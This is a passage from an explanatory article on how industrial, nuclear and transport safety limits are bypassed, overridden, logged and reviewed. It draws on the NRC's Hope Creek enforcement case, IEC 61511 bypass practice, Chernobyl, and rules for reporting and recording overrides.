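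NRC's *Notice of Enforcement Discretion for Hope Creek Generating Station* (2025) describes the rest of the day. The NRC heard around noon that a request might be coming. The plant began reducing power at 8:15 p.m. On a conference call at 8:30, the owner, PSEG, asked for 28 more hours to finish work on A. Crews would work around the clock, and staff would do nothing that might disturb B or C. They had suspended welding and other hot work.

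PSEG calculated that the 28 hours would add 3.0 in 10 million to the chance of core damage and 3.7 in 100 million to the chance of a large early release. Both increases were within the guidelines. If the risk builds up evenly, the release figure would have reached its guideline after about 38 hours, leaving about 10 hours for the repair to overrun.

The NRC agreed at about 9:15 p.m. Staff had A working again six minutes later, 14 minutes before the deadline, and the plant never used the notice.

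The NRC's August inspection report, *Hope Creek Generating Station* (2025), is more critical of the owner. During a test of D on 23 January, the pressure drop across its oil filter was 13 psi. It was normally about zero, and anything over 10 required a written report, but staff marked the test satisfactory. On 26 January operators drained about half a litre of water from one of D's oil tanks. The control room supervisor suggested checking the engine's main oil supply for water, but after talking to the shift manager concluded that there was no need. Staff then took A out of service. Later that day engineers asked for the same check, but nobody did it.

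The laboratory result from the 23 January test arrived at about 12:30 p.m. on the day of the request. The oil contained 35,980 parts per million of water, against the plant's limit of 1,000. Inspectors concluded that D would probably not have performed its function in an emergency.

PSEG had told the NRC that it could not reasonably have avoided the need for a notice, because it had not anticipated D's failure. The people on the call may have believed that, but the plant had received several warnings before it gave up its other generator. A repair in early February did not fix the cause, and water was back in the oil on 19 February. The NRC (2025) sent a special inspection team because the fault had recurred, and the plant traced the leak to the packing in an oil cooler. The August report proposed a finding of low to moderate safety significance, and Collins, the NRC's acting regional administrator,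 later cited PSEG in *Notice of Violation*.

### When staying on line also pays

Suppose a 1,000-megawatt reactor's allowed repair time runs out at midnight, with the repair one day from finished. On the invented figures used earlier for a broken pump, running for another day adds 0.11 in a million to the chance of core damage, while shutting down adds 0.4 in a million. The owner says staying on line is safer, and the figures support this. Staying on line would also bring in $1.2 million, at an assumed price of $50 a megawatt-hour.

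The emergency rule should not help this owner. A deadline isn't an emergency, nothing threatens the public at midnight, and shutting down is an obvious lawful action. An orderly shutdown still gives adequate protection, and although the owner could object that it is the more dangerous choice, the difference is about 0.3 in a million. The owner also had the whole day to telephone the NRC. The emergency rule's weakness is that the NRC finds out only later whether the claim was honest, and the person who approved the decision may have been a manager with a sales target.

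An airline captain with a failed engine might fly past a suitable airport to reach one where the airline has mechanics and spare aircraft, and explain that the runway there is longer. That may well be true, but Rule 91.3 excuses only as much rule-breaking as the emergency required, so the captain would have to show that the longer runway mattered. Nobody can check this before the landing, and passengers would not want the captain to wait for a check.

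The NOED fits the reactor case best because the NRC does not rely on the owner's word. It calculates the risk itself, and the plant keeps to its shutdown schedule in the meantime. The NRC's guideline is also stricter than the limit an owner would set by weighing only money. If a core-damage accident cost $500 billion (another assumption), such an owner would accept an added risk of up to 2.4 in a million for a day's sales of $1.2 million, which is almost five times the guideline.

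An owner who stands to profit may still be right, but has a reason to believe its own argument too easily. Some parts of that argument are also hard to check in an evening. At Hope Creek, the NRC could test the risk estimate against its own model, but it could not easily test the claim that the fault was unforeseeable. The inspection findings on that point came out six months later.

The same claim appears in Dominion Energy's *Request for Enforcement Discretion from the Shutdown Requirement of Technical Specification 3.7.1.2* (2026), a draft for the Millstone 3 reactor in Connecticut. A backup cooling pump had failed to reach full pressure within 90 seconds, and the company sought 48 extra hours to adjust it. The pump had failed the same test in 2023, taking 187 seconds. The company blamed a different fault for that failure and argued that nobody could have foreseen the new one because the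 pump had done well in tests since then. A sceptic might ask why the plant didn't have a better plan ready after the first failure.

Few requests end in a recorded refusal. The NRC's public list, *NOEDs Issued to Power Reactor Licensees*, has 24 entries for 2015 to 2025, none marked as denied. Only two entries since 2000 are marked as denied. The list leaves out owners who decide not to ask after talking informally with NRC staff, so it does not show an approval rate of nearly 100%. The small number of entries does suggest that notices have not become a routine way to keep selling electricity.

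For severe weather, the procedure also requires a government body or an independent one, such as the regional grid authority, to have decided that there is an emergency. The owner's own claim that the public needs the power is therefore not enough, and the owner has to give the NRC the name and telephone number of the official who made that decision.

### Many people can stop, but do they?

Very few people can authorise running past a limit. At a reactor, only a senior operator, someone above them, or a regional head of the NRC can do so. Far more people have the authority to order a stop. Everyone on a US offshore platform has it, as does every worker, including contractors, at many construction, chemical and energy companies.

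People don't always use the authority they have, and the best numbers on this come from aviation. Airlines set criteria for a stable approach, such as the right speed and rate of descent at a certain height, and pilots who don't meet them are supposed to break off the landing and go around. The Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit that studies air accidents, reported in 2017 that crews did so on only about 3% of unstable approaches. Most of the other 97% ended in uneventful landings, which is probably part of the reason crews continue. A crew that has landed safely from a slightly fast approach a dozen times has learned that the rule is cautious. Going around also carries risks, burns fuel and makes the flight late.

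Workers on the ground report doing better, though not well. In a survey by the consultants Phillip Ragain and colleagues, published in 2011, more than 2,600 employees in several industries said they stepped in on only about two in five of the unsafe acts and conditions they noticed. The true rate may be lower, because these are self-reports. A common reason for keeping quiet was that they expected the other person to become defensive or angry.

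Fear of the employer also matters. In March 2010 the drilling company Transocean commissioned a survey of its rigs, including the Deepwater Horizon, which exploded the next month, killing eleven people. According to press accounts of the results, only about half the workers interviewed felt they could report actions leading to a risky situation without reprisal. They attributed the fear more to decisions at headquarters in Houston than to their bosses on the rig.

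The supervisor at Hope Creek was not trying to stop anything and only wanted an oil sample, which would have taken a few minutes and needed a small bottle of oil. The doubt disappeared in much the same way, in a conversation with somebody more senior. NRC inspectors classed this as a weakness in "conservative bias", the habit of requiring proof that an action is safe before going ahead, rather than going ahead until it is proved dangerous.

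Most companies could not calculate a figure like aviation's 3% for their own operations. An airliner's recorders capture every approach, including those that should have ended in a go-around and didn't. A plant that counts only the times somebody stopped a job has no record of the times somebody considered stopping one and kept quiet.

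## How is a safety function switched off for a time without losing protection?

A plant can lose a trip during normal operation because a technician has switched it off for testing. The usual rules for such bypasses in chemical and oil plants come from IEC 61511, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) measures major-hazard sites against this standard or an equivalent, according to its *Discipline guidance*.

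The standard covers safety functions. Each is a complete protective job, such as the vessel's trip, from the sensor through the logic to the valve.

### Why switch it off at all?

A shutdown valve may stand open for years, and nobody will know it has seized until somebody tries to close it. The Indian edition of the standard's guidance, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2008), gives the example of a valve that develops a dangerous fault about once in 50,000 hours. If the plant tests it weekly, a fault stays hidden for half a week on average and takes eight hours to repair, so each fault leaves the plant without the valve's protection for about 92 hours. The valve therefore fails on about 0.18% of the occasions when the plant needs it. By the same formula, a valve tested once a year would fail on about 8.8% of them.

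Testing also reduces protection if it requires a bypass. A two-hour bypass for each weekly test would add up to 104 hours a year, or 1.2% of the time, which is over six times the protection lost to hidden faults. The plant in the example avoids this because it works in batches, and software checks the valve each time it operates.

Repairs are the second reason for a bypass, and start-up is the third. A furnace has a safety function that cuts off the fuel when the sensor detects no flame. If that function were always active, nobody could light the burner, because the fuel has to flow before there is a flame.

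Spare equipment reduces the need for bypasses. AIChE's *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass* (2018) recommends enough redundancy for staff to repair one device without disabling the whole function. The logic must then treat the missing device correctly. Suppose a plant trips when two of its three sensors vote to trip, and a technician removes one. If the logic counts the missing sensor as a vote to trip, either of the other two can stop the plant. If it counts the missing sensor as reading normal, both of the others must vote to trip, which makes a missed stop nearly fifty times as likely on the earlier figures for the vessel.

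### An afternoon without the trip

Suppose the vessel has only one pressure sensor, which has started to drift. A technician needs six hours to replace it, and the vessel has to keep running.

She requests the bypass in writing, naming the sensor, the reason and the six hours. Ed Marszal, the president of Kenexis and a contributor to the US committee on the standard since 1994, recommends treating this as a temporary change to the plant, in the system that handles other modifications. (His company sells software for it.)

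An engineer then assesses the risk, starting with what the trip protects against and what else could provide that protection. AIChE advises caution about issuing a permit while the plant is unstable, and against combining a bypass with other unusual operations. Starting the compressor sends a surge through the vessel, so nobody will start it that afternoon.

The next step is approval, and Marszal suggests that instrument engineers, operations and management may each need to sign. Several signatures don't guarantee a careful review, and AIChE warns that approvers under time pressure can slip into a "seems OK to proceed" frame of mind.

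The permit also needs a time limit. The second edition of IEC 61511 requires plants to define the longest time a safety system may stay bypassed while the process runs (Derbyshire, 2016, *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2 and what it means*). Marszal would take the limit from the plant's reliability calculation, which already assumes a repair time. That time is often 72 hours, which he traces to the working week. If a device fails at 5:30 on a Friday afternoon, the day shift can repair it on Monday.

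The calculation behind a 72-hour repair limit also accounts for how often repairs happen. If the sensor fails once in ten years, 72 hours per repair averages about seven hours a year. Allowing the same 72 hours for an annual test would be a mistake. Derbyshire notes that some plants make the opposite mistake, assuming a repair takes eight hours when in practice it takes much longer. The second edition therefore tells them to keep spare parts ready. The permit should also state what happens if the six hours run out while the sensor is still disassembled; the safe default is to stop the process.

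The second edition also requires compensating measures while the trip is off, and where there is no duplicate device the measure is usually a person. Marszal's checklist covers which gauge the person watches, at what reading they act, what they do, and whether they have time to do it. In the worst case, the vessel's pressure rises by 1 bar a second, so an operator told to close a hand valve at 85 bar has 15 seconds before the pressure reaches the 100 bar limit. If the valve takes 10 seconds to close, he has 5 seconds to notice the reading and start turning, which isn't realistic. Telling him to act at 75 bar instead gives him 15 seconds to do so. Somebody should also test the hand valve and the second gauge beforehand, as AIChE recommends for equipment chosen just before a bypass.

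The technician switches off the trip only at this point. Under the first edition of the standard, IEC (2003), a key lock or password must protect the bypass switch, and an alarm or a written procedure must alert the operators. Alarms and the manual shutdown button should keep working. Engineers can also disable a function in software by "forcing" a value, such as fixing the pressure reading at 70 bar whatever the instruments measure. Marszal recalls that forcing was once forbidden. The standard now allows it for maintenance, with a procedure and controlled access.

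After the repair, the plant has to restore the trip and check it. The second edition requires a full test, so the technician feeds the new sensor a high reading and confirms that the trip responds. She then returns the switch to normal and removes any forced values. A colleague should confirm both, and the bypass log entry stays open until then. A plant that skips these steps may run for months without a working trip.

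### The arithmetic

A demand is an occasion when the plant needs a safety function, and engineers sort safety functions into integrity levels by how often they fail on demand. A level 1 function fails on between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 demands, and a level 2 function fails on between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. Levels 3 and 4 are stricter.

A safety function that fails on 0.5% of demands stops 199 out of 200 dangerous events. This cuts the risk 200-fold, which puts the function in level 2. The failure rate is realistic, since a level 2 function in the Bureau of Indian Standards guidance fails on about 0.41% of demands, mostly because of the sensor and the valve.

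Now suppose the plant bypasses the safety function for 48 of the 8,760 hours in a year. The function is then off 0.548% of the time and misses every demand that comes in those hours. During the rest of the year it still misses 0.5% of demands.

missed demands = (99.452% × 0.5%) + (0.548% × 100%) = 0.497% + 0.548% = about 1.05%

Dividing 1 by 1.05% gives about a 95-fold cut in risk. Two days switched off have halved the function's protection for the year and moved it down to level 1.

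If the operator responds successfully to nine in ten demands during the bypass, the second term falls to 0.055% and the total to about 0.55%.

| Over one year | Demands missed | Risk cut by | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bypass | 0.50% | 200 | 2 |
| 48 hours bypassed, nothing in its place | 1.05% | 96 | 1 |
| 48 hours bypassed, operator works nine times in ten | 0.55% | 181 | 2 |

The function can be off for up to about 44 hours a year without cover and stay in level 2. If the operator covers for it, the function could be off for about 19 days a year.

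There is reason to be cautious about those 19 days, because an annual average hides the higher risk during the bypass. While the trip is off and nobody is watching, a pressure surge is 200 times as likely to get through as on a normal day. With the operator watching, it is still 20 times as likely.

The calculation also assumes that the 0.5% does not already include time for tests; otherwise the plant counts that time twice. It assumes that the operator does not rely on whatever has failed, so a second gauge on the same blocked pipe would not help. Finally, it assumes that the operator succeeds nine times in ten, which is the most that British guidance allows for an operator answering a basic alarm. An operator who is also watching three other jobs will do worse.

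Some engineers would tolerate longer bypasses. *Using Time-at-Risk to Set Maximum Time That an IPL Can Be Bypassed* (Bridges, 2022) treats a safety function's probability of failure on demand as an order-of-magnitude estimate. Bridges's firm, Process Improvement Institute (2025), accepts a one-off bypass if this probability stays below 3.16 times its starting value, the point at which the firm would round it up to the next power of ten. For a function that fails on 1% of demands, this allows about 190 hours in a year with nothing in its place. The firm restricts the method to cases of strong need. That restriction is necessary because the estimated risk can triple before the rounded figure changes, and uncertainty about the starting value doesn't make the increase smaller.

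### Starting up

The most doubtful assumption is that demands on the safety function arrive evenly through the year. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB, 2005) pointed out that during start-up, staff have to establish steady flows, levels, temperatures and pressures in large equipment while many jobs are under way at once and many automatic systems are under manual control. Staff who bypass trips during start-up therefore do so when the process is least stable and the people standing in for the trips are busiest.

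The accident figures all suggest higher risk in start-up and other infrequent operations, but they are poor. A later CSB digest reports that accidents are five times more frequent in start-up than in normal operation, a figure that comes from a 1992 study of large property losses. The digest also says that most accidents happen in start-up, a small part of a plant's life. Both can't be true if "five times" means per hour, because a plant that spends 2% of its hours starting up would then have only about 9% of its accidents in that phase. In refining, a 2010 study put half of all incidents in start-ups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. Of the 38 serious incidents that the CSB investigated between 1998 and 2005, three happened while staff were starting up continuous equipment, killing 22 people and injuring more than 170.

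If the hourly rate of demands is five times as high during start-up and all 48 hours of bypass fall then, the function with no substitute now misses 3.2% of the year's demands and cuts the risk only 32-fold. An operator who responds successfully nine times in ten brings the reduction back to 133-fold. If the workload lowers the operator's success rate to one in two, the reduction is only 55-fold, and at one in four the operator adds very little protection.

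*When should you bypass your safety system?*, a Control Engineering article by an employee of Siemens, which supplies automatic safety systems, argues against the usual excuses for doing start-ups by hand. One is that start-ups are short and rare, but the article argues that they are also when operators can least spare attention. Another is that start-ups are too complicated to automate, in which case, it argues, they are too complicated to leave to a stressed operator.

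His example is a vessel of granules that dries gas and warms up as it works. If four of its six temperature readings fall below 110°F (43°C), the safety function isolates the vessel. The vessel is cold at start-up, so in the manual procedure staff bypass all six sensors, set six valves, raise the flow every two minutes, and restore the sensors one at a time within ten minutes. In the automated version, an operator presses one button to start an override that lasts at most ten minutes. If the vessel is still too cold by then, the system shuts it down. AIChE also recommends automatic timers. With a timer, a forgotten bypass causes a needless shutdown instead of leaving the plant running unprotected.

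Start-up accidents can also begin with a change that nobody thought of as a bypass. At the Williams plant in Geismar, Louisiana, staff had fitted valves years earlier to keep one of two heat exchangers as a spare. Their review missed the danger of liquid trapped between closed valves. EPA's *Risk of Chemical Accidents During Process Startup* (2021) reports that on 13 June 2013, operators sent hot water through the spare while the valves on its other side were shut. The trapped liquid vaporised and the exchanger burst, killing two people and injuring 167.

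### Chernobyl

On 25 April 1986 the staff of Unit 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, began a planned shutdown that they used to test whether a turbine, while spinning down, could power an emergency pump for the 40 to 50 seconds until the diesel generators took over. They blocked the emergency cooling system at 2 p.m., as the plan required, so that it would not start by mistake. The grid dispatcher then asked for electricity, so the reactor stayed at half power until after 11 p.m. with its emergency cooling off.

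Soon after midnight the reactor's power collapsed to 30 megawatts of heat, about 1% of its maximum. The crew withdrew control rods to raise it to 200 megawatts and went ahead with the test, although the plan called for at least 700. At 12:43 a.m. they blocked the trip that shuts down the reactor when both turbines stop. The test began at 1:23, and 36 seconds later the shift foreman ordered a shutdown. By later calculations, the power reached 100 times its maximum within four seconds.

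In September 1986, INSAG, an advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency, published its *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident*. The group relied on Soviet experts who had blamed the operators, and it named errors and "wilful violations of procedure" as the major factors. It warned that some details might prove wrong, and in 1992 it revised much of its account in *The Chernobyl Accident*, known as INSAG-7.

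| What the crew did | INSAG in 1986 | INSAG in 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked emergency cooling | Broke a safety principle, but played no part in the explosion | Allowed with the chief engineer's approval, which they had |
| Blocked the turbine trip | A key violation, since the trip would have saved the reactor | Required by the procedures at low power; the trip might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
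| Changed the trips on the steam drums | A serious violation | Left the low-water trip working at one of its two settings; the rules would have allowed disabling it |
| Ran below 700 megawatts | Forbidden | No rule forbade it, though one should have |
| Left too few control rods in the core | A violation | A violation, and more dangerous than the crew knew |

The second row changed because of the reactor's design. In this type of reactor, extra steam in the core could raise the power, which made more steam. The control rods had graphite sections on their lower ends. When a fully withdrawn rod started to go in, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Water absorbs neutrons, so the reaction there sped up before the rest of the rod could slow it down. Full insertion took 18 seconds. Staff at Ignalina, a plant of the same type in Lithuania, had noticed the effect in 1983. The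 chief designer told the other plants and promised changes but made none. So the shutdown itself may have finally destroyed the reactor, and the trip the crew had blocked would have started the same shutdown 36 seconds earlier.

Most of the safety bypasses at Chernobyl on the night of the accident would have passed a check against the operating procedures, but those procedures did not rest on adequate safety analysis. Nobody had worked out what the reactor would do at 200 megawatts with nearly all its control rods out, so an approval could confirm only that a bypass followed the procedures. The crew did not know that the number of rods in the core affected how strongly steam raised the power. The computer that calculated the number was 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes.

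The cooling system bypass had a smaller version of the same fault. The chief engineer had approved it for a test, and it lasted about 11 hours, during most of which the plant was generating electricity. INSAG thought the bypass had no effect on the accident but saw it as a sign that the plant took its protections lightly. A time limit on the approval would have forced somebody to reconsider the bypass when the dispatcher called.

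INSAG still criticized the operators, who had changed the test on the spot when they could not reach the planned power. It called some of their decisions "most ill judged". The technical account also remained in dispute. Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer, argued in Nuclear Engineering International that INSAG was wrong to think the high flow of cooling water had made boiling start at the bottom of the core. He had his own conduct to defend, but INSAG said it could not be certain what began the power surge.

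After the Chernobyl accident, the Soviet authorities barred operators of RBMK reactors from bypassing the emergency protection while at power, and fitted a two-key system. They also displayed the reactivity margin, measured in control rods, in the control room, sped up the shutdown system and reduced the effect of steam on the reaction. The two keys stop one person from acting alone, but on the night of the accident a second key-holder who consulted the procedures would probably have agreed to the bypass.

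## What is recorded about an override, and who reviews it?

A second key-holder can refuse an override only before it happens, and anyone who judges it afterwards, from the next shift to the regulator, relies on the record of it.

Suppose at 2:14 a.m. gauge A, which triggers the example vessel's trip, jumps from 70 to 96 bar in one second, and the feed valve closes. Gauge B, on a separate pipe, reads 71. The operator decides gauge A has failed. With her supervisor's approval, she forces the valve open, and the vessel runs without its trip until a technician repairs the gauge.

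| Item | Sample entry | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Limit concerned | High-pressure trip, 95 bar | Leads reviewers to the analysis behind the limit and to earlier overrides of it |
| Measured state | Gauge A 96 bar, gauge B 71 bar, compressor off | Shows what the operator could have known |
| Who decided | J. Harlow, operator | Reviewers know whom to ask |
| Who approved | S. Webb, shift supervisor, 2:19 a.m. | Shows whether somebody with authority agreed, and whether that was before or after the act |
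| Reason given at the time | "A rose 26 bar in one second, B steady. A is faulty." Written 2:20 | Nobody can later fit the reason to the outcome |
| Start and end | Valve forced open 2:21; trip tested and back in service 5:50 | Gives the time without protection; a blank end means the trip may still be off |
| Compensating measure | Second operator at the hand valve, watching gauge B, to close it at 75 bar | Shows what protection remained |
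| Outcome | Added 9:30 a.m.: loose wire in gauge A; gauge B never above 72 bar | Tests the reason and tells engineers what to fix |

The log needs separate entries for the operator's reason and the outcome. By 9:30 everybody knows about the loose wire, so an explanation written then would probably sound more certain than the operator was at 2:20.

A reviewer can use the entry to check whether the override was worth the risk. If a real surge needs the trip once a year, and the operator at the hand valve misses one surge in ten, the chance of a surge getting through in three and a half hours is about 1 in 25,000. At the costs assumed earlier, the expected loss from a burst is then £4,000, compared with £50,000 for a needless stop. But this holds only if gauge A really was faulty. A 1 in 2,000 chance that it was right and the vessel was about to burst would by itself add an expected loss equal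 to the cost of the stop. The case for the override therefore depends almost entirely on gauge B, and the reviewer should find out whether the two gauges share a power supply or anything else that could make both read wrongly. The reviewer might still conclude that the operator should have left the valve shut until the technician arrived, even though the override ended well.

### One hour, then sixty days

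The owner of a US reactor has one hour to tell the NRC about an emergency departure from the technical specifications. eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* (10 CFR 50.72) sets the telephone deadlines, and its *Licensee event report system* (10 CFR 50.73) requires the written report.

| Deadline | Events |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | An emergency departure from the specifications; the declaration of an emergency |
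| 4 hours | The start of a shutdown that the specifications require; an unplanned trip while the nuclear reaction is running |
| 8 hours | A seriously degraded safety barrier; a fault that could have disabled a safety function |
| 60 days, in writing | Every emergency departure, and most of the other events above |

These deadlines are maximums, and telephone reports are due as soon as practical. If a crew starts an untested pump under the emergency rule at 2 a.m. on 1 March, the plant must phone the NRC by 3 a.m. and submit the written report by 30 April.

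The owner must keep reporting during the event. Staff must immediately pass on any worsening of the plant's condition, how well their response is working, and any plant behaviour they do not understand. Reporting unexplained behaviour gives engineers outside the control room a chance to recognise something the crew has missed. If the NRC asks, staff must keep a line open to it.

The written report must make sense to a reader who knows reactors but not that particular plant. It covers the plant's condition beforehand, the times, the causes, the safety consequences and the corrective actions. Unlike the vessel's entry, it also covers matters such as which equipment was already out of service, how staff discovered each failure, and any similar events at the plant that the owner knows about. Having to list earlier events makes it harder for an owner to call a fault unforeseeable. The rule does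 not specifically require the report to include who approved a departure or what reason they gave at the time. The only person the report must name is a contact who can answer questions about the event.

These reports can reveal combinations of faults that look harmless individually. In October 2024, the Callaway plant in Missouri reported that one of its control room air-conditioning systems had been out of service at the same time as the emergency generator on the opposite side of the plant. The specifications prohibited this combination, according to the NRC's public list, *Licensee Event Reports that may report Defects and Noncompliance*.

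The NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) extended the agency's reporting deadlines to match when it needs the information in order to act. The newer Part 53 rules keep the one-hour notice for emergency departures, but they let owners send the four-hour and eight-hour reports by means other than the emergency telephone system if they confirm that the NRC has received them (eCFR).

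### The pilot's report

A pilot who breaks a flight rule in an emergency, as 14 CFR 91.3 allows, must send the FAA a written report only if the FAA asks for one. The rule doesn't set a deadline or specify what the report must contain. A separate, stricter rule requires airline captains to report any deviation through the airline within ten days after returning to their home base.

The lighter rule is reasonable for a private pilot who climbed 300 feet to avoid a flock of birds. But under it the FAA cannot count such deviations, so it cannot tell whether pilots are using their emergency authority more often or whether one airport has an unusual number of emergencies. The pilot also writes the account weeks later, perhaps already knowing that somebody has complained.

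### Recorders that the operator cannot edit

Automatic recorders don't depend on anyone's memory. The European Train Control System (ETCS) brakes a train if it passes the point it has permission to reach. A signalling fault can leave a train waiting at such a point with clear track ahead, so the driver has an override function. European operating rules require the driver to get the signaller's authorisation before using it. Under the system's default settings, which each country may change, the train must be stationary when the driver selects the override. The automatic braking then stays off for at most 60 seconds or 200 metres, and the train may not exceed 30 km/h.

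When a driver uses the override, a unit on the train called the juridical recorder stores the event, along with the time, the train's speed and position, the operating mode and the driver's identity number. The unit is called juridical because it supplies evidence for legal inquiries. The driver has no control that changes these entries. The signaller's authorisation is a separate record, so investigators can compare the two. They would ask a driver who used the override at 10:42 with an authorisation timed at 10:45 to explain the difference.

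UN Regulation 157 requires cars that steer and brake themselves in a motorway lane to have a data storage system for automated driving. This system logs when the automation starts and stops, when it asks the driver to take over, and when it begins an emergency manoeuvre. If the driver takes over, the log shows whether they used the steering wheel, the brake, the accelerator or the off switch. Each entry has a date and a time accurate to one second.

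The regulation requires that the data be protected against tampering, such as erasure, and remain retrievable after a serious crash. The memory must hold at least 2,500 entries, which the regulation equates to about six months of use. Once the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest. The log is designed to show whether the car or the person was driving at a given moment, and it does that well, but it does not include images of the road or the driver's reason for taking the wheel.

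### Making changes visible

A plant's own log is easier to alter than a sealed recorder, because the company that might want to change it also owns the computer. The plant can copy each entry, as staff write it, to a computer run by people who don't report to the operations department. If a manager later edits the original, it will no longer match the copy.

Chained hashes let reviewers check a log for changes without a full second copy. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, changing a single comma gives a completely different one, and in practice nobody can construct a second text with a matching hash. In a chained log, each new entry includes the hash of the entry before it.

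Suppose the vessel's override is entry 212, and a manager changes the end time from 5:50 to 2:50 so that the trip seems to have been off for half an hour. The code of entry 212 changes and no longer matches the copy in entry 213. If he corrects the copy, the code of entry 213 changes too, and so on to the end of the log. A computer can redo the whole chain in seconds, so somebody who controls the whole log can still falsify it unless an outsider has the latest code. If the plant sends that code to the regulator every midnight, nobody can rewrite an earlier day without producing a code that differs from the regulator's. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta described this kind of linking in 1991, and their company later printed a code each week among the classified advertisements of the *New York Times*.

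This protects an entry only after somebody has written it. The chain preserves a false reason as securely as a true one. An override that nobody entered leaves no trace unless a separate automatic record, such as the valve's position, shows that something happened. A faulty sensor fills the log with wrong readings, and no log can record a person's motive. An accurate record also helps little if nobody acts on it. For example, Hope Creek's staff had the high oil-filter reading on record when they took another generator out of service.

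### Who reviews, and what can they change?

The quickest reviewer is usually the next shift supervisor, who can see that a trip is still disabled and restore it within minutes. The plant's safety reviewers take longer, but they can change a procedure or ask engineers to reconsider a limit. Both work for the company that profits from keeping the plant running. If the head of operations approved the vessel's deviation, a reviewer who reports to them is badly placed to criticise it.

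The NRC's reviewers come from outside the company, but some of them, the resident inspectors, have offices at the plant. The NRC can demand more information about an unusually complex event, cite the owner for a violation, and keep a reactor shut after a breach of a safety limit. Keeping a reactor shut is the strongest of these powers because the owner loses money every day until the review satisfies the NRC. An emergency departure does not automatically bar a restart, provided the plant meets its specifications again.

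Outside review depends on the reviewers hearing about the event. In 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, petitioned the NRC to abolish all telephone notices for events short of a declared emergency. *Reporting Requirements for Nonemergency Events at Nuclear Power Plants* (Furstenau, 2024), a paper to the commissioners from the agency's acting head of operations, gives the staff's response. The staff proposed dropping six of the notices and keeping five, including the one-hour notice of emergency departures, and estimated the net saving at $3.7 million to $4.7 million over the lifetime of the rule.

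One of the notices on the list covers faults that could have disabled a safety function. The NRC normally posts such notices on its website by the next business day. Without them, headquarters and the public would learn of some events later. One employee formally objected that dropping the notices went against the NRC's principle of openness and would shift work from the owners to the resident inspectors. Another staff member suggested keeping the main notices but allowing more than eight hours to submit them.

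The objection has some force, but it does not apply equally to all six notices. The 60-day written report would still cover three of them, though weeks later: emergency cooling discharges, the starting of other safety systems, and possible losses of a safety function. The written-report rule has no matching item for events that prompt a news release, contaminated people taken to hospital, or major losses of emergency communications. Furstenau expected inspections and other existing processes to identify those events.

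The NRC later merged this proposal into a larger one (NRC, *Rulemaking Activities Planned*, 2026). The larger proposal came out in September 2026 with 30 days for public comment. It would update the notices and cut routine recordkeeping, according to a trade-press report (gHale, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, 2026).

NRC staff have also proposed changes to the exercises in which mock attackers test a plant's guards. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* reports that annual inspection hours for these exercises would fall from 287 to between 149 and 170. Plant owners could write the exercise scenarios themselves, subject to NRC approval. Security exercises are separate from overrides, but these changes would similarly make review less independent, because the NRC would see less and the owners would choose more of what it sees.

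### Punishment and honest reporting

People who expect punishment tend to report less. In 2001 Denmark passed a law that made air traffic controllers' incident reports confidential and protected the controllers from penalties. Naviair, the country's air traffic control company, received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. Most of the increase presumably came from controllers reporting incidents they would previously have kept to themselves.

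The United States has run a similar scheme since 1976. Pilots send reports to NASA, which removes the names, and the FAA waives the penalty for a violation if the pilot reported it within ten days and meets other conditions. One condition is that the violation was inadvertent, such as misreading an altitude. An override is deliberate by definition, so the scheme gives little protection to somebody who broke a rule on purpose for a good reason.

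Reviewers should instead judge an override by whether the decision was reasonable given what the person knew. The NRC announced that standard for emergency departures in 1982. It protects an operator who acted on a sensible reading of the gauges and was wrong, but still allows a penalty for one who overrode a shutdown to finish the batch. Reviewers can apply the standard only if the readings and the operator's reason were recorded at the time. Operators therefore have an interest in making a full entry, as long as they trust the reviewer to apply the standard fairly.

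### Counts as early warnings

Accidents at a single plant are too rare to show whether it is getting safer, but trips, bypasses and breaches of limits are common enough to count. API 754, a recommended practice that the American Petroleum Institute first published in 2010, arranges such counts in four tiers. It followed a CSB recommendation made after the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people.

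Tiers 1 and 2 count actual releases of dangerous material, with the worst in Tier 1. Tier 3 counts events that stopped short of a release, such as an excursion beyond a safe operating limit or a demand on a safety system. Tier 4 measures how well the plant follows its own rules, for example whether staff had approval and interim safeguards when they ran with a defective safety device. In the vessel's log, a trip at 95 bar belongs in Tier 3, and a bypass without a signed permit would fit in Tier 4. Under the practice, the first two tiers are meant for public comparison between companies and the others mainly for use within a site, because plants differ too much in how many trips they install and where they set them.

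Small counts also vary by chance. A vessel that averages two trips a quarter will have five or more in about one quarter in twenty, even if nothing is wrong. A site with twenty such vessels should therefore expect, on average, one of them to have that many each quarter. Engineers should investigate, but a single bad quarter is weak evidence that anything has changed.

A falling trip count can be worse news than a rising one. Suppose the vessel's trips drop from four in January to none in February. The engineers may have fixed the compressor's start-up surge, or the night shift may have begun to bypass the trip before starting the compressor. The bypass hours in the log show which happened, so a plant should always read them alongside the trip count. The Danish figures on voluntary reports call for the same caution, because a jump may only mean that people have started to trust the system.

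Targets add to the pressure on operators not to shut down. The NRC counts a reactor's unplanned trips per 7,000 hours of operation (nearly ten months), including shutdowns that operators order by hand, and more than three can bring extra inspections. An operator who stops the reactor because of a strange noise therefore raises a figure that managers want to keep low, even though operators are supposed to be free to stop it without blame. A plant can reduce this conflict by reviewing early stops separately and leaving them out of bonus calculations.

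## How do overrides go wrong in practice?

Much of the data on overrides comes from medicine, because doctors and nurses override warnings every day and hospital computers log each one. A reactor operator, by contrast, may go a whole career without using emergency authority to break a rule.

### How often do clinicians override warnings?

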